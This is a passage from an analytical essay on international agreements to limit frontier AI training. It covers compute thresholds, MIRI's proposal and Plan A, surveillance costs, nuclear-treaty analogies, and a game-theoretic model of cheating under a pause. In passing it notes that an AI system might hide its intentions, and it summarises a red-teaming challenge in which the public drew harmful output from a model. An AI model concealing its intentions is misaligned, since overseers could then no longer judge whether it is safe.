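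Alternatively, they could keep lowering the threshold so that the most capable legal model got no better. A ban that starts at $10^{24}$ would have to fall to $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ in five years at the threefold rate. One H100, which costs around $30,000, could do that much computation in seven weeks. At the sixfold rate the ban would fall to $1.3 \times 10^{20}$, which the same chip could do in a day and a half. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years, or a year and a half at the sixfold rate. A rule written for a handful of companies would apply to university laboratories, small firms and eventually people with powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

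These sums assume a steady rate, but real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer alone (the design behind today's language models) brought a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years' progress at once. Small users may also gain less than the averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer's advantage over an older design was about sixfold in runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP and 28-fold at $10^{17}$. If many improvements help mainly in large runs, a ban on large runs would remain more effective than the table implies, and governments would have less reason to pursue small developers.

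MIRI's thresholds, like those in existing law, would miss any work that developers moved from training to inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns about this problem.

Plan A's capability ceiling doesn't weaken in the same way, because it applies to any model that is too capable, however little computation was used to train it. But regulators would have to measure capability reliably, and they would still depend on dangerous training needing many chips. The governments in the scenario therefore try to get most of their progress from more computation and to hold back better algorithms.

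### Costs to researchers and small developers

MIRI's main argument for restricting research is that, if science keeps advancing, a limit on training will either stop working or have to cover everybody's computer. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to hold a training limit for long. They add that a method very different from today's might need few chips, so limits on chips wouldn't stop it.

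A ban on ideas is harder to keep narrow than a ban on large training runs. A statistician who finds a faster way to train models of hospital infections may also have found a faster way to train a frontier model. Cautious researchers would probably avoid much harmless work, as with the American rules on dangerous pathogens. The approved list would also delay the use of new methods, even in permitted models.

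The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite position and wants AI research to be public. A commenter on its scenario argued that this was reckless and that governments should punish researchers who spread new techniques. A co-author replied that such a rule would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, in addition to the usual harms of restricting speech, though he was open to it if governments could reduce those harms. Another participant pointed out that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do it without the other finding out. Publication would reduce the advantage governments gain by cheating, but it would also teach everyone else the method, so it looks safe only while dangerous models need more chips than anybody can hide.

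Small developers would have different complaints. MIRI's thresholds would not affect most hobbyists, since hardly any individual owns 16 H100s. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, and many university departments and start-ups have that many. They would have to declare their chips and might have to move them to a monitored centre. Scher and colleagues reply that owners could continue to use the chips remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. That would address the complaint about moving the chips, but developers might still need permission to train. A hospital in Leeds that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, might need approval from American and Chinese inspectors unless it had an exemption. Companies that had trained large models before the agreement would face no new rivals.

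Plan A would let companies keep competing but would ban new advanced open-weight models. Small firms could no longer download a new model and run it privately, and would have to rent one in a monitored data centre. When the forum critic pressed one of the authors, he or she said the plan would still work without this ban. If so, negotiators should probably leave it out, since it places a large burden on permitted users for a modest gain in safety.

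### Surveillance

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips, training runs and researchers. They suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries, and argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, since others will see new surveillance without a comparable danger to justify it.

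Plan A also raises a privacy concern. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments would have physical access to nearly everything that passes through AI, in readable form. The plan promises some customers that companies won't store their conversations, but it caps this fully private service at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, one millionth of the cap for services without that promise. In a society that used AI for business, politics and private advice, this access would expose almost everything. The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, credits the authors with good intentions but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

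In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten replies that the plan mainly regulates specialised AI chips, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop or a phone. The rules would make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America but would otherwise have little effect on freedom. This answers fears about hardware well, but it doesn't address the privacy of conversations. On that issue, the scenario's author also conceded to the forum critic that a much larger share of use could be private. He argued that Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries than a race would, and let the public see how companies train it, which would make abuse harder.

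The critic replied that governments could adopt the plan's monitoring and drop its privacy protections, since nothing in the plan prevents this. The author didn't dispute this and asked whether the alternatives were any better. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors have less reason to look at what people do with AI, but only while the models in use are harmless.

### Forgone benefits

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, quoted in the same survey, thinks Plan A sacrifices property rights to gain time on a problem that markets are already solving, because customers want AI that does as they ask. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied that the plan is to scale quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only then. On the scenario's own assumptions, people would give up very little, because cancer cures would arrive in the 2030s and the main delay would be to superintelligence.

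MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial AI, cost industry and investors money, and surrender America's lead in AI. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these losses. Their exemptions would preserve some benefits, particularly from specialised medical models, but not those that depend on more capable general models.

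Both plans would be expensive mistakes if superintelligence were several decades away. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he can't tell whether it is. He suggests that supporters and opponents agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and take a pause much more seriously if enough of them occur. People who expect no catastrophe would give up little by agreeing to this. But the survey's author objects that AI developers have long rushed past supposed red lines. The warning signs would also probably appear only after someone had trained a dangerous model, when a limit on training alone would no longer be enough.

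## How long a limit on AI training could last and how it would end

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, may be the most successful long-term limit on a dangerous technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 states belong to the treaty. The treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead. But it has lasted more than half a century while leaving power reactors and nuclear medicine legal, which is roughly what supporters of a limit on AI training hope for.

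### A bargain that became permanent

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and countries that already had the technology promised to share it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but had to negotiate towards disarmament.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. If enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb goes missing, they aim to notice within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further, they allow a year. Inspectors used to visit mostly the sites that governments declared, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries have since given them wider access. In *International Agreements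 to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks governments accepted such intrusive inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

Some governments were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years. A conference would then decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, but could not choose to end it immediately. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, and agreed on stronger reviews and a goal of banning all nuclear tests. This made the treaty more durable, but countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the others to disarm. Many have since lost patience, and 95 have signed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, though no country that has them has signed it.

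Any party can leave the NPT with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Only North Korea has left. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

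The right to civil nuclear technology made the NPT attractive, but it also lets a country build up much of what it would need for a bomb before giving notice of withdrawal. A limit on AI training that left data centres in use would have the same weakness. The NPT also let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a limit on AI training would require the United States and China to hold back their own most advanced work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, replies that they have more reason to do so because an AI system is much more likely than a nuclear weapon to harm the country that owns it, but this gives governments a good reason only if they believe it.

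### What the 1963 test ban left alone

In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People had come to fear the fallout from these tests, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders.

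Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but the public largely stopped worrying. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16% did in 1964. The treaty was one cause, and better relations with the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis were another. The treaty removed the part of testing that seemed to threaten people's own children, which reduced much of the pressure to stop the rest. Governments didn't agree on a ban on all tests until 1996, and that ban has never come into force.

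The 1963 treaty worked very well as a limit on fallout. The three original signatories have kept to it for over 60 years, even though hardly anybody campaigns for it, because they could test underground instead. So a limit may not need lasting fear if it is easy to obey. But a limit on AI training could also be easy to obey because developers can get dangerous capabilities through work it doesn't cover. Voters might then wrongly assume that the government had dealt with the problem.

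### The fear that a pause never ends

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, warned in 2023 that a temporary pause could become indefinite. He thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than a decade with no fixed end. He argued that a pause would tend to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. A longer pause could also be harder to end, because ending it would risk a bigger jump in capabilities. Governments do sometimes make temporary pauses permanent, as Germany did with the reactors it ordered shut for three months in 2011.

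Barnett worried most about enforcement. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people, and he concluded that a ban could last only under "a worldwide police state".

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies with a thought experiment. Someone who learned in 1978 that no new American nuclear plants would be built until 2023 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. Instead, one industry stagnated and the rest of society carried on. The essay blames regulators for nearly all of the stagnation, which is too simple because growth in electricity demand had also slowed sharply, but this doesn't weaken its point about ordinary life.

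It also doubts that banned research would simply move abroad. Innovation depends on a few places with skilled people, money and reliable courts, and these are hard to recreate. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop countries from copying it afterwards. AI is harder to control in some ways, because researchers can work remotely and send finished software anywhere, but control is made easier by the fact that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

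The reply makes a police state look unlikely in the first few decades, but it is less convincing about whether a limit would keep working. The essay predicts that progress in algorithms would slow dramatically during a long pause because talent and investment would move to other industries. Under a narrow limit, most of that talent and investment would stay, because companies would still earn a great deal from permitted AI and would keep paying researchers to make it more efficient. Some of the researchers' methods would also make forbidden training cheaper. Permitting other AI, which keeps the public content, could therefore make the limit fail sooner.

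AI Impacts says most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, so we can learn little from it about a pause of a thousand years. A pause that long would require each generation to persuade the next that the limit was worth keeping. The essay argues that a police state would have to do this too, because it couldn't survive once even its own elite stopped believing in it.

How bad an endless pause would be depends partly on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if we count everyone who might ever live, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay of even ten million years. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* instead focuses mostly on people alive now. All of them will die unless medicine improves enormously, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Under many of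 his assumptions, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

Whether another year of delay saves lives depends on how long the pause has already lasted, as a crude calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay saves more living people than die because of it only if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. The first year of a pause might easily do that, but the thirtieth probably wouldn't, unless safety research had been stuck and then suddenly succeeded. However, the assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death is very optimistic, and people who care about their descendants would accept a longer delay.

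### The fear that a pause collapses

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down enough to prepare. The group's Plan A therefore aims to finish preparing by about 2040.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the group doesn't want to wait much longer. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips, perhaps 1.5% of those that already exist, and the group calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Over time, better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous training within reach of a university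 laboratory. These risks suggest finishing within a decade or two.

The first pause in nuclear testing is a good example of what the group fears. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all stopped testing in 1958, without a treaty, but they kept designing weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

Kokotajlo expects the same problem with AI. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if an agreement broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would prevent this by destroying the data centres built since the agreement began. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so that each country could easily reach its rival's computers. If the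 agreement failed, the owners would destroy their data centres rather than let the rival seize them. But by then most people in the scenario live on the citizen's dividend, which depends on computing power, so destroying the data centres would also wreck the permitted uses of AI that support them.

The AI Futures Project's alternative to its *AI 2040 Plan A* is a longer and more complete pause, which it calls Plan S. The group thinks even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The choice between the plans depends mainly on how stable the agreement would be and whether building more capable AI early on would help with safety, and the group isn't very sure of either. In the discussion below Plan A, a co-author calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better. One commenter would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guesses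 that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

The 2040 date is also less firm than it looks. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, and Astral Codex Ten would accept waiting until 2100 if trustworthy AI advisers recommended it. That is sensible, since a race in 2040 would be as dangerous as an earlier one if nobody had learned to control the resulting AI. But it means Plan A could also become the endless pause that Barnett feared, or collapse as its designers predict Plan S would.

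### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how long a pause could hold if each side might secretly break it. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

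If both countries agree to pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can therefore catch up in 5.74 months. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time.

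Gan then gives each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2 to the country that cheats. A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets only 0.6, so it would rather restart training once it finds out, and a cheat who is caught in time ends up in an open race.

Let $m$ be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a continuing breach, and $w$ the response window in months. The cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

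$$(1-e^{-mw})\times 1.0 + e^{-mw}\times 3.2 \le 2.5,$$

which means that $mw$ must be at least 0.383. If the window halves, monitoring has to be twice as intense.

Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race, which is $2.5-1.0=1.5$. So $m$ can't exceed $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. Combining the two conditions gives the shortest window at which the agreement still works:

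$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

The table shows how the window shrinks in the example. Each country gets 1.0 from racing, so cooperation has to be worth at least that much after monitoring costs.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed ($m$) | Value of cooperating after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
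| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. If it costs half as much, the agreement works until at least month 31.8. The model doesn't apply from then on, because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36 and the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

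These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and says no evidence guides some of them. Small changes to the assumptions can change the results a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date moves to month 10.9. If both countries commit to equally good safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so there would be no agreement at the original monitoring cost.

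The model also assumes that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In the example, a leader that waited through the whole pause would be overtaken but would still be the first to reach the level of top human experts after restarting. Governments that cared only about reaching that level first would therefore have less to fear from cheating. However, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating still leaves a cheat with a 68% chance of escaping detection in time. Cutting that chance to 5% at the start of the pause would take more than four times as much monitoring as countries are willing to pay for.

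The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it creates a problem for a limit that leaves ordinary AI in use. As customers use more AI each year, their spending pays for more chips, and more chips leave less time to respond to cheating. Inspectors could help by keeping new chips in monitored buildings, where a government couldn't easily use them in secret. Governments could also slow the growth in chips, and in Gan's model the time to respond wouldn't shrink if computing power stopped growing. But the limit would then affect ordinary users too, much as a data centre moratorium does.

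Beliefs may also change during a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests if its government thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but the reasoning is sound within the model. It also implies that a successful pause could undermine itself, because governments may come to think the danger was exaggerated if nothing goes wrong for ten years, just as Americans stopped worrying about nuclear war while the weapons remained.

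### Rules for loosening the limit

Finke looked at how earlier treaties end and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. The treaties mostly set out how a country could leave.

| Treaty | Original term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years | Parties made it indefinite; North Korea left |
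| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | Extended by 5 years, then expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

This may be because most of these treaties restrict things their supporters never want back. Many supporters of a limit on AI training want more capable AI eventually, so they need a condition for relaxing the limit, which earlier negotiators could do without.

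Finke judges possible conditions for loosening the limit by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, so that it is met only once the danger has fallen, even if companies try hard to meet it on paper. It should be verifiable. It should leave countries enough control over their own affairs that they don't prefer to cheat. It also helps if an earlier treaty has used a similar condition. Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last.

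Everyone can verify when a five-year limit ends, but the passage of time is no evidence of safety. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition for ending the limit, but it is harder to check. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too early.

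Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years. During that time a new international organisation would work out conditions for loosening it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The member countries would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

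Putting off the hardest question makes an agreement easier to sign, and the organisation could learn from how the limit works in practice. But five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so the members would probably need much cheaper monitoring. A fixed compute threshold would also have become considerably less effective by then.

### What each ending would do to public trust

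A fixed end date is the easiest rule for the public to understand. It suits Kokotajlo's description of his group, quoted by Semafor, as "not exactly de-growthers", and it should reassure people who suspect that "temporary" means forever, though every extension would make them more suspicious. If the limit ended on time while the danger remained, everyone else would have reason to feel betrayed. Companies could also buy chips in advance and start enormous training runs as soon as the limit ended.

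If experts decide when a limit ends, the public has to trust them. The dispute over virus research in Wuhan shows how badly that trust can suffer when the agency that funded the work also decides whether the rules cover it. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies that want to build it, while others have spent their careers warning against it. A council drawn from both groups might be fair, but its members would disagree very publicly.

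A rule that loosened the limit after several years without a serious incident would be simple, but it would reward companies for hiding incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several in 2026, and might have been slower to disclose them if each disclosure had delayed their next model's release by another year. Finke also points out that people who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

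The public could also decide when a limit ends. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in would give people the say that many opponents of data centres feel they lack. However, many Americans in the institute's survey said they would never allow superhuman AI, so a government would have to decide in advance how much support was enough, and whether a referendum or an ordinary election could show it.

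Finke's proposal leaves the conditions blank at first, so people who fear an endless pause and people who fear an early end can both imagine the worst. Public hearings would help, but the default outcome if talks fail matters more. Under Finke's draft, the limit ends unless the members agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to agree. If the limit continued by default, a government that wanted to stop AI for good could also refuse to agree.
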